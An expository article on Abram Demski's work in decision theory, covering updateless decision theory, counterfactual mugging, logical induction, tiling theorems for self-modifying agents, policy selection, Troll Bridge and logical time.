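# Abram Demski on updatelessness, policy selection and logical time

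## Counterfactual mugging and the case for updateless decisions

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will bring about. In the standard account, an agent starts with a prior, the probabilities it holds before it observes or computes anything further. It updates those probabilities as evidence comes in, then takes the action with the highest expected utility under the updated probabilities. Theories that work this way are called updateful. The two best known are causal decision theory (CDT), which counts only an action's effects, and evidential decision theory (EDT), which also counts everything else the action would be evidence for. In 2009 Wei Dai proposed an updateless decision theory (UDT) on the forum LessWrong. A UDT agent also takes in evidence, but it responds in the way that has the highest expected utility under the prior.

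Abram Demski is an AI safety researcher best known for *Embedded Agency* (2019), which he wrote with Scott Garrabrant. The paper surveys what makes good reasoning hard to formalise for agents that are part of the world they act on. Since 2017 Demski has written about whether a rational agent should act on what it has learned or on the plan it would have chosen before learning it.

### A coin that has already landed

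The usual example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a reliable and honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first learns all this when Omega appears, reports that the coin landed tails, and asks for the money, and the two will never meet again.

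A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. From the prior, the policy of paying on tails is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the agent has seen tails, paying is simply a loss of $100, because the $10,000 belongs to a course of events that did not happen. CDT and EDT both advise refusal at that point, while UDT advises the agent to pay. Nesov closed off one consolation in advance. He stipulated that the coin is deterministic, so that an agent who believes in many quantum worlds cannot tell itself that copies of it elsewhere are collecting the winnings.

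An updateless agent can still act on what it learns. The philosopher William MacAskill raised an objection that suggests otherwise. Suppose someone's prior was that they prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but they have since tasted both and found that they prefer hummus. The choice that does best by the prior seems to be avocado, which is absurd. Demski replied that UDT evaluates responses to information, and that by the prior itself, choosing hummus if they discover they prefer it is better than choosing avocado no matter what. The updateless and updateful choices are the same here, as they are in most of ordinary life.

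They differ when somebody else's behaviour depends on what the agent would have done in other circumstances. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a variant of the mugging that specifies this dependence exactly. Omega uses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand, and lets the agent watch some demonstration flips. If Omega decides whether to reward the agent on heads by considering only what the agent would do after the flips it actually saw, an updateless agent's best policy is to estimate the bias from those flips. At the stakes above, it should refuse to pay only if the probability of tails exceeds 100/101, which would take an unbroken run of a hundred demonstration tails. If Omega instead pays out on heads with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, summed across all the flips it might have seen, the agent should ignore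 the demonstration and pay as if the coin were fair.

### Choosing an action and choosing a policy

Dai's first version of the theory, UDT 1.0, deals with one observation at a time. Write p for the prior, u for utility, o for the present observation, Aₒ for the actions available there, and π⋆ for the agent's own policy. The agent chooses

π⋆(o) = argmax over a ∈ Aₒ of Eₚ(u | π⋆(o) = a)

That is, it takes the action a with the highest expected utility, supposing that it responds to o with a. The UDT 1.0 agent calculates this expectation with p even after observing o, so in the mugging it compares $4,950 with $0. An updateful agent would use p conditioned on o and compare −$100 with $0.

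Dai had assumed that good individual choices would add up to a good overall strategy, because the theory accounts for the logical correlations between different instances of the same agent. He reported an apparent counterexample in a passage quoted in a comment on *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, a later post about the theory. Demski and his co-authors illustrate the problem with two buttons. An experimenter asks an agent to press red or green, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time it has been asked, and has it choose again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these terms throughout.

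Green is the better plan. But "first time" and "second time" are different observations, so a UDT 1.0 agent chooses each press separately and can only assign a probability to the other. If it thinks its other self will press red with probability q, then pressing red has an expected value of 5q dollars and pressing green 10(1 − q), so red looks better whenever q is above two thirds. An agent with an unlucky prior can therefore press red twice and collect $5, even though it applied the formula correctly both times.

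Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, optimises the whole policy at once. With Π for the set of all policies,

π⋆ = argmax over π ∈ Π of Eₚ(u | π⋆ = π)

The agent now compares four policies, worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and presses green both times. This fix takes more computation, since two actions and thirty possible observations already give more than a billion policies to compare.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

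Both formulas take the prior as given, which is a large assumption for an agent with finite hardware. Such an agent has logical uncertainty, meaning that it is unsure of facts that follow from what it knows but that it has not yet computed. For example, the definition of pi determines each of its binary digits, but anyone who has not computed a distant digit should give even odds on 0 and 1.

A digit like that can serve as a logical coin, which replaces the coin flip with a mathematical fact. Omega might ask for $100 if the digit is 1 and, if it is 0, reward an agent that would have paid. For an agent that has not computed the digit, the policy of paying is worth $4,950, as before. An agent that has computed the digit and found a 1 knows that the rewarded case contradicts arithmetic, whereas a coin could have landed the other way. In the comments on the August 2024 post *A Defense of Open-Minded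 Updatelessness*, Demski remarks that paying seems compelling for a very distant digit and less so for digits nearer the beginning of pi.

To give an agent probabilities for such statements, Demski relies on logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. The traditional defence of the probability axioms is that someone who violates them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. This defence assumes a bookmaker who knows exactly what the bettor knows. In mathematics it is unclear what that means, because some consequences of what one knows are easy to draw and others would take centuries. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require only that no simple and quickly computed betting strategy can exploit the agent's beliefs. A logical inductor is an algorithm that meets this standard. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the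 longer it runs.

An agent that runs its inductor for another hour observes nothing new in the world, but its probabilities change, and its choices may change with them. Thinking longer is therefore a kind of updating, and an agent that aims to be updateless has to decide whether to act on its own calculations, just as it had to decide whether to act on seeing the coin. So Demski and colleagues replace the "observation" in the formulas with the agent's complete list of beliefs, which makes a policy a function from states of belief to actions.

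This raises two difficulties. First, the inductor has no ready estimate of how likely it is to end up in a given state of belief, because a statement listing all its current probabilities is much longer than any statement to which it currently assigns a probability. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished construction, Bayesian Logical Induction, deals with this by imposing extra constraints on beliefs about very long statements. Second, a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so a plan that looks best from them is more or less arbitrary, and it is hard to say how much an agent should know before it commits.

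### The agent that rewrites itself

One argument for caring about what looked best from a prior the agent has since revised starts with an updateful agent that learns of Omega's scheme the day before the toss and can edit its own code. Because it has not yet seen the coin, it calculates that rewriting itself to pay on tails is worth $4,950, and it does so. Nesov describes a cruder way to get the same result, a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it turns Omega down. An agent that follows UDT needs neither, since it already does what it would have wanted to commit itself to. Demski and colleagues treat this as a test of rationality, on the grounds that a decision theory that recommends switching to a different one is in some sense inconsistent.

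CDT agents that can modify themselves would not necessarily become UDT agents. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a blackmailer who relies on predictions from an agent's original source code. A CDT agent considers precommitting to refuse such blackmail, but it leaves its code alone because it reasons that its decision now has no influence over the instance of itself that matters to the blackmailer. It would do better to reason that the other instance will decide as it does, in which case nobody would have tried to blackmail it. Self-modification lets a CDT agent fix only the failures it can still causally prevent. EDT has a similar instability.

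The argument also has a second half. If instability counts against CDT and EDT, then someone has to show that UDT is stable. The property in question is tiling: a design tiles if an agent built that way has no reason to change the design in itself. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* Demski stages a conversation with an interlocutor who presses the self-modification argument on him. He answers that he knows of no tiling theorem for UDT, and that its stability is therefore "only a conjecture". (He also had doubts about trusting the prior at all.)

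### Theorems about stability

Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport published some theorems in March 2025. They were motivated by AI safety, where researchers would like to know that a system able to modify itself won't want to remove its safeguards, but the results are about agents in general.

In their formalism, a self-modifying action forces the agent's policy to contain particular responses to particular observations. Each such action has a twin that looks the same from outside but modifies nothing, as when a robot only pretends to take a soldering iron to its circuits. The effective policy eff(π) is the policy π with each self-modification replaced by its twin and the responses that the self-modification would have forced written in directly. It yields the same outward behaviour as π without any self-modification.

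Policy Fairness is the assumption that only effective behaviour matters, so if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then π₁ and π₂ have the same expected utility under the prior. Some such assumption is needed, because otherwise the environment could punish agents for not modifying themselves. Let π be any policy that involves self-modification. Since eff(π) involves none, eff(eff(π)) = eff(π), and by Policy Fairness π and eff(π) have the same expected utility. Every self-modifying policy therefore has an equally good alternative without self-modification, so a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

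Demski and colleagues rightly call this "not very satisfying". The agent picks its entire policy in one maximisation, so no earlier self ever has to trust a later one. They appeal to the Vingean Principle, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named in 2013. It holds that a tiling result should allow for an agent that cannot predict what its successor will do and trusts the successor on more abstract grounds. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for people to work on tiling with him, Demski observes that trust is easy when you can anticipate everything the other party will do, but that being able to do so is not at all realistic.

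UDT 1.0 looks more promising here, since its agent decides each case under uncertainty about the others. But it can fall into the red-button trap, which would give it a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1. The paper's first theorem for UDT 1.0 excludes the trap by assuming that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, the agent judges each action in that policy at least as good as its actual action. Together with Policy Fairness, this assumption yields tiling, but the authors concede that it comes close to assuming that the agent thinks well of its own decisions, which is what they wanted to explain.

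Their second attempt makes the agent reason about itself, and the assumptions are easiest to follow in the order the proof uses them.

1. Each self-modification fixes the response to exactly one other observation and cannot force further self-modifications (Limited Self-Modification). Its expected utility equals that of its harmless twin, on the supposition that the agent would have given the forced response anyway (Fine-Grained Fairness). A self-modification is therefore worth no more than the best pair of ordinary actions, one now and one later.
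2. The agent expects to do at least as well as that best pair if it knows only that its later action will be "whichever one belongs to the best pair" (Faith in Joint Argmax).
3. The agent is certain that the action belonging to the best pair is also the one that looks best when it considers the later observation alone (Action Coordination).
4. The agent is certain that it will choose by the UDT 1.0 rule, though it need not know what the rule will select (Knowledge of Decision Procedure). It therefore already expects the good later action, and forcing that action gains it nothing.

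This is a real improvement because the agent trusts its later self based on how that self decides. But much depends on the second step, in which the agent must know how valuable its future choice will be without knowing what the choice is. The authors compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean Principle. The theorems also don't yet cover agents with logical uncertainty. Demski and Martín Soto had worked out a version of UDT for that setting in 2023, but by Demski's account it was not a very good one, and it did not lead to a tiling theorem. In his *Understanding Trust Project Update* of January 2026, he describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. The 2025 theorems concern a special class of self-modifying actions that are certain to work, whereas in the follow-up every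 action has some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

A commenter on the August 2024 post had already identified the most important premise, which is that the agent's later decision may correlate, according to the prior, with facts that its earlier decision does not correlate with. From the earlier standpoint, it is then better to fix the choice now than to let the later self choose on the basis of those correlations. In the commenter's example, either a person decides now whether to program an AI to take some action, or the AI decides on the same action itself a thousand years later, when it has become a superintelligence. The person's decision presumably correlates with those of other humans and evolved species, and the superintelligence's with those of other superintelligences.

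Demski replied that tiling always depends on assumptions, so it is more useful to ask when a theory tiles. The counterexample can be ruled out by assuming that an action has the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that enforces it. He granted that this is a big assumption, but thought it the kind that UDT should need, since a fair environment responds to an agent's policy and not to the "rituals of cognition" behind it. The commenter agreed that the assumption would suffice but declined to rely on it in practice. Demski then fell back on the view that theorems of this sort are sanity checks on easy cases. The paper of the following March includes the disputed premise as a formal assumption, Fine-Grained Fairness, so anyone persuaded by the commenter's example will reject the theorem from the start.

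### What a decision problem tests

Even if there were a perfect tiling theorem, a defender of CDT could agree that it pays to be the kind of agent that hands over the $100 and still insist that handing it over is the wrong act. Demski takes up this reply in *Coherent Care*, an essay he published on 27 February 2026 with particular friends in mind who do not accept UDT.

His example is Transparent Newcomb. Omega shows the agent two transparent boxes. The small one always contains money. Omega fills the large one only if the agent would leave the small box behind on seeing the large one full. When the agent sees that the large box is full, CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes, since the money is in plain view and the small box adds to it. UDT recommends leaving the small box, because agents that would take both never find the large box full and get only the contents of the small one.

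In an earlier post, *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski recalls having believed that CDT and EDT are equivalent, on the assumption that an agent always gives each available action a probability above zero. He was moved towards UDT partly by thinking about cases where the agent must give an action probability zero, such as Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor.

Demski attributes a compatibilist view to Daniel Herrmann and finds similar views in MacAskill and Cole Wyeth. On this view, UDT doesn't conflict with CDT or EDT because it answers a different question. UDT identifies the best policy, while CDT and EDT identify the best action. MacAskill, for instance, holds that one can call defection the right act in a prisoner's dilemma and still say that the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates.

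Demski's reply depends on a distinction between a decision-point and a decision problem. A decision-point is a state of belief together with a set of available actions, and a decision procedure is a function from decision-points to actions. Demski defines a decision problem as a function from decision procedures to worlds, so it specifies what happens under each procedure. The outcome can depend on what the procedure does at several decision-points, including merely hypothetical ones, as in counterfactual mugging, but not on the procedure's source code.

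This definition lets us ask whether a procedure fits into a problem at all. In the Smoking Lesion, a gene causes both a tendency to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. A CDT agent therefore smokes. But if it knows that it follows CDT, it knows that it will smoke whether or not it has the gene, so the population's statistics cannot be accurate for it. Demski calls a problem observation-calibrated for a procedure if, each time the problem calls the procedure, the probabilities supplied match the true probabilities given the observation. The Smoking Lesion fails this test for CDT, while Transparent Newcomb passes because any procedure can be run through it mechanically.

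If we then score procedures by their average result on observation-calibrated problems, the best procedure leaves the small box in Transparent Newcomb and pays in counterfactual mugging. UDT specifies an optimal procedure for every such problem. Demski concludes that the two camps are giving competing answers to the same question.

The compatibilist can object that scoring a procedure by its average result looks very much like asking about policies again. There is also a second standard, subjective-state calibration, that favours updateful procedures. It requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate across every occasion on which it holds them, including occasions inside Omega's imagination. An agent that sees a full box must then allow that it may be the imagined one, so it can leave the small box on ordinary updateful grounds. Demski prefers observation-calibration as the more general standard,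 though he admits he could come to think the two equally expressive.

He puts more weight on the idea that an agent is a collection of decisions with a common purpose, and that good advice should not set its parts against one another. Calling an act right while wishing to be an agent that would never do it creates that conflict. This leaves some room for updateful behaviour. An agent may refuse Omega without conflict between its parts if its uncertainty about how the coin landed is part of its uncertainty about what it values, so that it cares only about utility in the real world. Demski says he has not fully worked this out.

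UDT also requires the agent to supply a prior, which CDT and EDT do not. A decision problem gives the procedure a decision-point, which contains the agent's present beliefs but not the prior it started from. CDT and EDT can work with that, although CDT also needs causal information. UDT therefore yields an optimal procedure for each observation-calibrated problem, but no single procedure that is optimal for all of them. The requirement is easy to meet for theoretical designs that already include a prior. For more lifelike agents, Demski says the main philosophical questions facing UDT's adherents include what the prior is supposed to be and which mathematical truths it should already contain.

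## Choosing a policy after a little thought

Demski's earliest detailed answer to the question of how much an updateless agent should work out before committing was a compromise he called policy selection. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, published on 1 December 2017, the agent thinks for a short while and chooses a policy based on what it has worked out so far. It then thinks for much longer and uses the policy to determine what to do with the results.

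### An early stage and a late one

The agent has a logical inductor and faces a series of decision problems numbered by n. In problem n, it can run the inductor up to stage n, which gives it probabilities Pₙ. Taking the action with the highest expected utility under Pₙ would be updateful about mathematics. In policy selection, the agent instead chooses its policy at an earlier stage f(n), where f grows much more slowly than n. Demski suggests f(n) = log n as an example. With logarithms to base 2, an agent that will reach stage 1,000,000 chooses its policy at about stage 20.

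A policy here is a program that takes Pₙ as its input and returns an action. Write Πₙ for the set of programs on offer, m for f(n), Eₘ for expectations under the stage-m probabilities, and U for utility. Then

bestₙ = argmax over π ∈ Πₙ of Eₘ(U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = π)

action in problem n = bestₙ(Pₙ)

This is close to UDT 1.1, with the inductor's state at stage m as the prior and its state at stage n as the observation.

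The formula refers to an unspecified problem x because, at stage 20, the inductor does not yet assign probabilities to statements long enough to mention a number as large as n. It can only consider "a problem whose early stage is this one". Demski expects this vagueness to do little harm, since the chosen program can look at the true n when it runs.

The agent also explores occasionally by running a random program from Πₙ instead of the best one. Without exploration, it could fail even to choose a utility of 10 over a utility of 5. If it started out convinced that taking the 10 would give it −10, it would never take the 10 and so never find out that it was wrong.

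The set of programs has to grow with n so that it eventually includes the best one. If it grows too fast, the inductor will have poor estimates for most of the programs, and the program with the highest estimate will tend to be overrated. Demski's remedy relies on the fact that no quick betting strategy can exploit a logical inductor. If the winning programs were overrated by δ on average, a bettor could profit by betting against every program within a smaller margin of the highest estimate. So the set only has to grow slowly enough for such a bettor to keep up, though Demski did not work out the rate.

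### The logical coin

Suppose Omega bases a counterfactual mugging on a distant binary digit of pi, at the usual stakes, and asks for the money if the digit is 1. At stage f(n) the agent still gives 0 and 1 even odds, so it selects a program that pays when asked. By stage n it has computed that the digit is 1. Paying now looks like a pure loss of $100, but the agent still pays because the program it selected earlier doesn't use the digit.

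This works only if the digit is too hard to compute by stage f(n). An agent that is already 99.9% sure the digit is 1 when it selects its policy expects to lose about $90 by paying, so it chooses to refuse. One can always choose a slower f so that the agent commits before it knows easier digits too, but it then takes longer to arrive at reasonable policies in general. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because an agent that accepts muggings over easy mathematical facts has to take crazier possibilities seriously. He complains that policy selection gives no guidance on how slow f should be.

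Stuart Armstrong asked in the comments whether the agent could look for muggings at the very beginning and immediately decide how to respond. Demski replied that the inductor's initial beliefs are too poor for it to recognise a mugging. He also doubted that information divides neatly into what an agent should use and what it should ignore. Choosing a policy handles both kinds, because the agent asks how it wants its action to depend on each piece of information.

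### Agent Simulates Predictor

The method is more impressive on Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem that *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* credits to Gary Drescher, an early contributor to these discussions. Newcomb's problem is like Transparent Newcomb, except that the agent cannot see into the large box. In Drescher's variant, the agent has far more computing power than the predictor, so it can repeat the predictor's calculation and learn what is in the large box before choosing.

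A weak predictor needs another way to foresee what a strong agent will do. Vladimir Slepnev's formal model gives the predictor stronger axioms, so it can prove things about the agent that the agent cannot prove about itself. Demski's version measures strength only by how long a logical inductor runs, because one that runs long enough learns to trust stronger proof systems anyway. His predictor runs to stage g(n), which is earlier than n, and fills the large box according to the probability it then assigns to the agent taking only that box. The predictor may be wrong at first, but if the agent settles into taking one box or taking both, it eventually predicts that choice correctly.

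Suppose the small box holds $1,000 and the large one holds either $1 million or nothing. An agent that maximises expected utility at stage n already knows whether the large box is full. Either way, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking only the large one, so the agent always takes both. The predictor learns this and leaves the large box empty, so the agent collects only $1,000 in problem after problem and would do better if it knew less.

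If the agent selects its policy at a stage f(n) well before g(n), it has not yet computed the prediction, so it can still treat the contents of the large box as depending on the policy it adopts. The predictor has time to repeat the selection and see which program won. A program that takes only the large box is therefore worth $1 million, and a program that takes both is worth $1,000. The agent selects the program that takes only the large box, and still follows it after working out that the large box is full.

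The exact policy depends on the predictor's rule. If the predictor fills the box whenever it thinks the agent at least 95% likely to take only the large one, the agent does best to do so with a probability just above 95%. The large box is then always full, and the agent also pockets the small one nearly one time in twenty, for an average gain of almost $50. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence, an agent that takes only the large box with probability q expects

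$1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − q)

which is greatest at q = 1.

Demski adds a case in which the agent's own existence is at stake. A creator wants flowers planted, inspects the agent's code, and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. With policy selection, the agent plants them as long as it does not yet know at stage f(n) that the creator ran it. But a designer might reasonably put axioms about the agent, or the agent's sense data, into the inductor from the start. The agent would then know that it exists before it could select a policy, and policy selection would no longer solve the problem so easily.

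### Blackmail and cooperation

In XOR Blackmail, a reliable predictor knows whether a rare disaster is about to strike the agent. It sends a letter demanding money if either the disaster will happen or the agent will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. An EDT agent that gets the letter pays, because paying is good evidence that there is no disaster.

At stage f(n), the agent compares policies before any letter has come. Letters arrive only when there is a disaster if its policy is to refuse, and only when there isn't one if its policy is to pay. The disaster is equally likely under both policies. With a 1% chance of disaster and a demand for $1,000, the policy of paying costs $990 on average without preventing anything, so the agent learns to refuse.

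Demski is much less sure about the prisoner's dilemma. He thinks a plausible outcome is a strategy he calls NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher than the probability it gives to the other player's cooperating. Matching the other player's probability rewards cooperation, but two players who only matched each other could get stuck anywhere, for example with both cooperating 30% of the time. The small addition pushes them upwards until both cooperate. NicerBot is not an equilibrium, as Demski points out, since anyone who faces it gains by cooperating slightly less. He guesses that play might hover in its neighbourhood, and that two agents with different choices of f would behave quite differently. (By 2019 he had concluded that policy selection does not solve the problem of coordination among several agents.)

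### Troll Bridge

Demski thought one problem defeated the method outright. A troll guards a bridge and blows it up if and only if the agent crosses in order to explore. Staying put is worth 5, a safe crossing 10, and an explosion 0. An agent that begins with a low opinion of the bridge will cross only when it explores, and each explosion will confirm its opinion. More surprising is the claim, which Demski credits mainly to Eisenstat, that an agent with a good opinion of the bridge will also end up refusing to cross.

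The argument applies Löb's theorem to the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets 0". By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself.

1. Suppose that by stage f(n) the agent has a proof of this statement, and suppose that it crosses all the same.
2. It must have crossed either because it was exploring or because its best policy was to cross. But an agent with this proof, and reasonably consistent beliefs, would see that staying is worth 5 and crossing 0, so its best policy would be to stay.
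3. It was therefore exploring, the troll blew up the bridge, and the agent got 0.
4. So if the statement is provable, it is true. The agent can follow this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove the statement outright. From then on it stays off the bridge except when it explores.

A slower-growing f does not help. With the logical coin, the digits can get harder as n increases, so if f grows slowly enough, the agent can never work them out by time f(n). But the argument about the bridge is a single proof that covers every sufficiently large n, so as long as f keeps growing, f(n) will eventually be late enough for the agent to find the proof.

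*Troll Bridge* (2019), in which Demski treats the problem at greater length, describes an agent that crosses safely for a long time, apparently learning that the bridge is sound, until one day it finds the proof and stops. In one version the agent would refuse to cross even if an explosion lowered its utility by only a millionth of a unit, because it is certain that the bridge would explode. Demski compares this with the Smoking Lesion, in which EDT advises against smoking because it is a sign of the gene. A commenter compares it with chess, where players have to work out where a move leads before they can call it insane. If they presume it is insane first, they may reject it only because they were always going to reject it.

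The AI researcher Paul Christiano did not believe the proof. He warned in a comment on the 2017 post that both Löb's theorem and the phrase "sufficiently large" need great care. A logical inductor works like a market in which the trades of betting strategies, called traders, set the probabilities. Christiano suggested giving 90% of the initial wealth to a trader determined to cross and seeing what happens when it tries. Demski answered that in one version of logical induction, a statement's probability jumps to 100% as soon as the inductor has a proof of it, so a trader that kept betting on the bridge would lose its money at once. In other versions the probability only rises quickly. Demski could see how that might block the argument, but he would be surprised if it did.

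He agreed that someone should check. He had not gone through the proof sketch in detail himself. The 2019 write-up shows that the reasoning traps several simpler agents, but it omits the proof for agents that use logical induction and does not discuss policy selection. The reasoning may also trap this agent, but that is less certain than the 2017 post makes it sound.

### A dirty trick

Demski called the proposal "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight", though one that solved more problems at once than any other he knew of. It works only if the agent selects its policy after its beliefs have become sensible and before it learns whatever it ought to be updateless about. The post gives no principle for finding that moment. Its results also cover only the agent's long-run behavior, which takes longer to reach when f is slow.

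Demski was also dissatisfied with the stability of policy selection. He thought it likely that a program selected for a whole sequence of choices would have no reason to replace itself with another that runs about as fast, because it could use the inductor to predict what the other program would do and then do that. But the policy is locked in, and the method doesn't guarantee that it will be able to look for better policies and copy them. Demski wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without coming to regret its own design, and he did not expect policy selection to produce one.

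Demski did take one philosophical lesson from the exercise. Someone looking at a decision problem from outside can substitute different agents and see how each fares, but an agent inside the problem can't, because for it things are simply as they are. The agent can recover something like the outside view by going back to an early state of belief, in which the result still depends on what it chooses. However, each amount of computation gives a different version of that view, and Demski saw nothing to mark any of them as correct.

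Christiano also asked how the proposal differed from UDT 2, an idea that Dai had sent to a private mailing list in January 2011 and later reposted in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. Dai started from a prisoner's dilemma in which one player has vastly more time to compute than the other. The slower thinker will probably simulate the faster one, see its choice as a settled fact, and defect. Dai therefore had agents choose both which program to turn themselves into and how long to think before doing so. A UDT 2 agent periodically interrupts its reasoning and asks which program it would be best to become now, with the option of thinking longer and asking again later. Dai thought this solved Agent Simulates Predictor, but when he reposted the idea he said he was not very happy with it.

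Demski knew of no problem that policy selection gets right and UDT 2 gets wrong. He claimed only that his version could be defined precisely, and that it was mostly updateless, to a degree set by f, while Dai's was totally updateless. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) further narrowed the difference between the two. Policy selection gives the agent a fixed time to choose a policy, but the agent can always choose the policy of thinking longer before it really decides. It can use that option well only if its early beliefs at least reflect how bad they are, which logical induction does not guarantee.

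Years after the original post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested in its comments that the agent could also choose how it selects a policy. It would run the inductor to stage f(f(n)), use those beliefs to decide how to use the beliefs of stage f(n), and use those in turn to decide how to act on Pₙ. Demski preferred to look for a way to respect human intuitions about what to be updateless about. He wrote that an AI that is too updateless could give up control to entities that we do not think exist, while one that is too updateful could miss the chance to cooperate with agents elsewhere in a multiverse who reason as it does.

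Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on the question, granted that extra levels can help in particular cases and said the two of them had tried some, but he denied that they address the general problem. He argued that being in a chaotic early state means having updated on too little, while knowing things one should have been updateless about means having updated on too much. To avoid both, an agent would have to know already which information to update on. It could know that only if it had a lucky prior or had thought for a long time, in which case it would have updated on everything. The logarithmic example supports him, since Ngo's top level would decide at about stage 4 when n is 1,000,000.

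### Who gets the money

In February 2018 Demski tried to divide the problem in *Two Types of Updatelessness*, starting from a difference between Agent Simulates Predictor and counterfactual mugging. In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent that leaves the small box gets $1 million, so the agent that makes the choice also gets the gain. Demski calls such cases all-upside. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that pays Omega loses $100, and the gain goes to another possible self that the agent no longer believes is real. He calls these cases mixed-upside.

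A commenter objected that the gains go to other possible selves in both cases. In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent that finds the large box empty and still leaves the small one gets nothing, but its policy of doing so prevents this situation from arising. Demski accepted the description and restated his distinction in terms of commitments. In an all-upside case, the commitment rules out some possible worlds and is an improvement however one shifts the probabilities. In a mixed-upside case, the commitment is a gamble whose value depends on the prior. At the usual stakes, paying Omega is worthwhile only if the prior gave the winning side a chance of more than 1 in 101.

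That matters because the real prior is unclear under logical uncertainty. Demski thought an agent might handle all-upside cases by one mechanism with firm guarantees and mixed-upside cases by another with weaker ones. Policy selection doesn't separate the two kinds and gets both right to the same limited extent. When someone later asked how the idea had fared, Demski said he still thought in these terms but had not yet solved either half by separating them.

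Slepnev, who writes on LessWrong as cousin_it, thought the division was irrelevant. He argued that an updateful agent would rewrite itself in advance to pay Omega, so only a fully updateless agent has reflective consistency, meaning that it doesn't want to replace its own decision theory. He considered theories without this property a waste of time, because an AI would not keep them for long.

Demski replied that full updatelessness may be impossible to combine with logical induction. His example was a mugging that depends on whether some large pseudorandom number is prime. The agent should be ignorant enough to pay, but not so ignorant that it fails to understand the problem and does something arbitrary. It is unclear how many rules of thumb about primes the agent may use.

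Suppose that Omega names a 300-digit number, pays $10,000 if it is prime, and asks for $100 if it isn't. About 1 in 690 numbers of that length is prime, so for an agent that knows only the length, a policy of paying has an expected value of about −$85, and the agent should refuse. If the agent first checks that no prime below 100 divides the number, the chance that it is prime rises to about 1 in 83. The policy is then worth about $22, and the agent should pay. If the agent goes on to run a full test and finds that the number is not prime, paying simply loses $100. Slepnev's argument requires the agent to keep to the policy that looked best from its prior, but any of these three states of knowledge could be the prior, and the best policy is not the same for all three.

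Another participant in the discussion proposed that the agent's starting point should be the state of ignorance from which Omega picked its mathematical fact. The reply was that nothing justifies using Omega's beliefs. An agent that follows its own prior has no reason to redesign itself, whereas one that follows Omega's would hand over money for the sake of worlds it never thought at all likely, just because Omega did.

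Demski thought the right theory might achieve reflective consistency without being fully updateless in mixed-upside cases. Otherwise, he told Slepnev, they might have to give up reflective consistency and find another way to get what they had wanted from it.

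## Logical time and games between agents that predict each other

In policy selection, the agent chooses early in its own computation, before it has worked out what a predictor expects of it. Demski's September 2018 post *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* introduces logical time to describe this kind of earliness. It is an informal ordering in which a computation comes after any other whose result it depends on.

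In his first example, a chess player thinks about moving a bishop, plays the game forward in their head, loses after several moves, and leaves the bishop where it is. Nobody played the losing game on a board, but the real game depends on it, so the real game is logically later.

The other example is Parfit's Hitchhiker. A traveller is stranded in the desert, and a driver will take them to town only if he expects them to pay on arrival, when they will no longer need him. Demski makes the driver Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading faces. Ekman has learned from other people how facial expressions relate to behaviour, and the same relationship holds for the traveller. That relationship comes much earlier in logical time than either Ekman's prediction or the traveller's decision, which is why the two tend to match.

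A commenter, dranorter, described the version of this story that had first made the term appealing. Ekman has just caught the traveller lying. Repeating the promise won't help, because the traveller is still the person who had to lie a moment ago. They need to show that they have since learned from the fate of the version of themselves who lied and died in the desert, and that no further thinking on the drive to town will change their mind.

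Demski offered logical time as an aid to intuition and asked readers not to take it too seriously. He did not want anyone to define it formally, except as part of existing work on logical causality. He thought it added only a convenient way of talking about that work. When another commenter suggested a name based on "functional", he said he preferred "logical" because it brings out the paradox that logical truths are timeless, yet any system for proving them has to prove some before others.

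### Being later and being earlier

An agent that wants to forecast an event tries to be later in logical time than the event. Two agents that want to forecast each other therefore compete to be later.

But being later is not always an advantage. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose that if both swerve, nobody gains or loses. If only one swerves, that driver pays the other $10. If they crash, each loses $100. A driver who works out that the other will go straight no matter what does best to swerve, so the better forecaster loses $10 to the driver who decided without looking.

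Traditional game theory lets each player come after the other in logical time. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so each choice depends on the other. Demski left open whether this is a flaw in the theory or whether prediction allows such loops.

### Why a single game can count as many

The claim in the title of Demski's post follows from a short argument.

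1. An agent forecasts what will happen in a game by looking at similar games that are small enough for it to work through.
2. These include the very same game between the same players, when both have had less time to think.
3. The agent's choice depends on how those games turn out, so they are earlier in logical time, and it can respond to them as it would to earlier rounds.
4. It can therefore use strategies for repeated games in a game that takes place only once.

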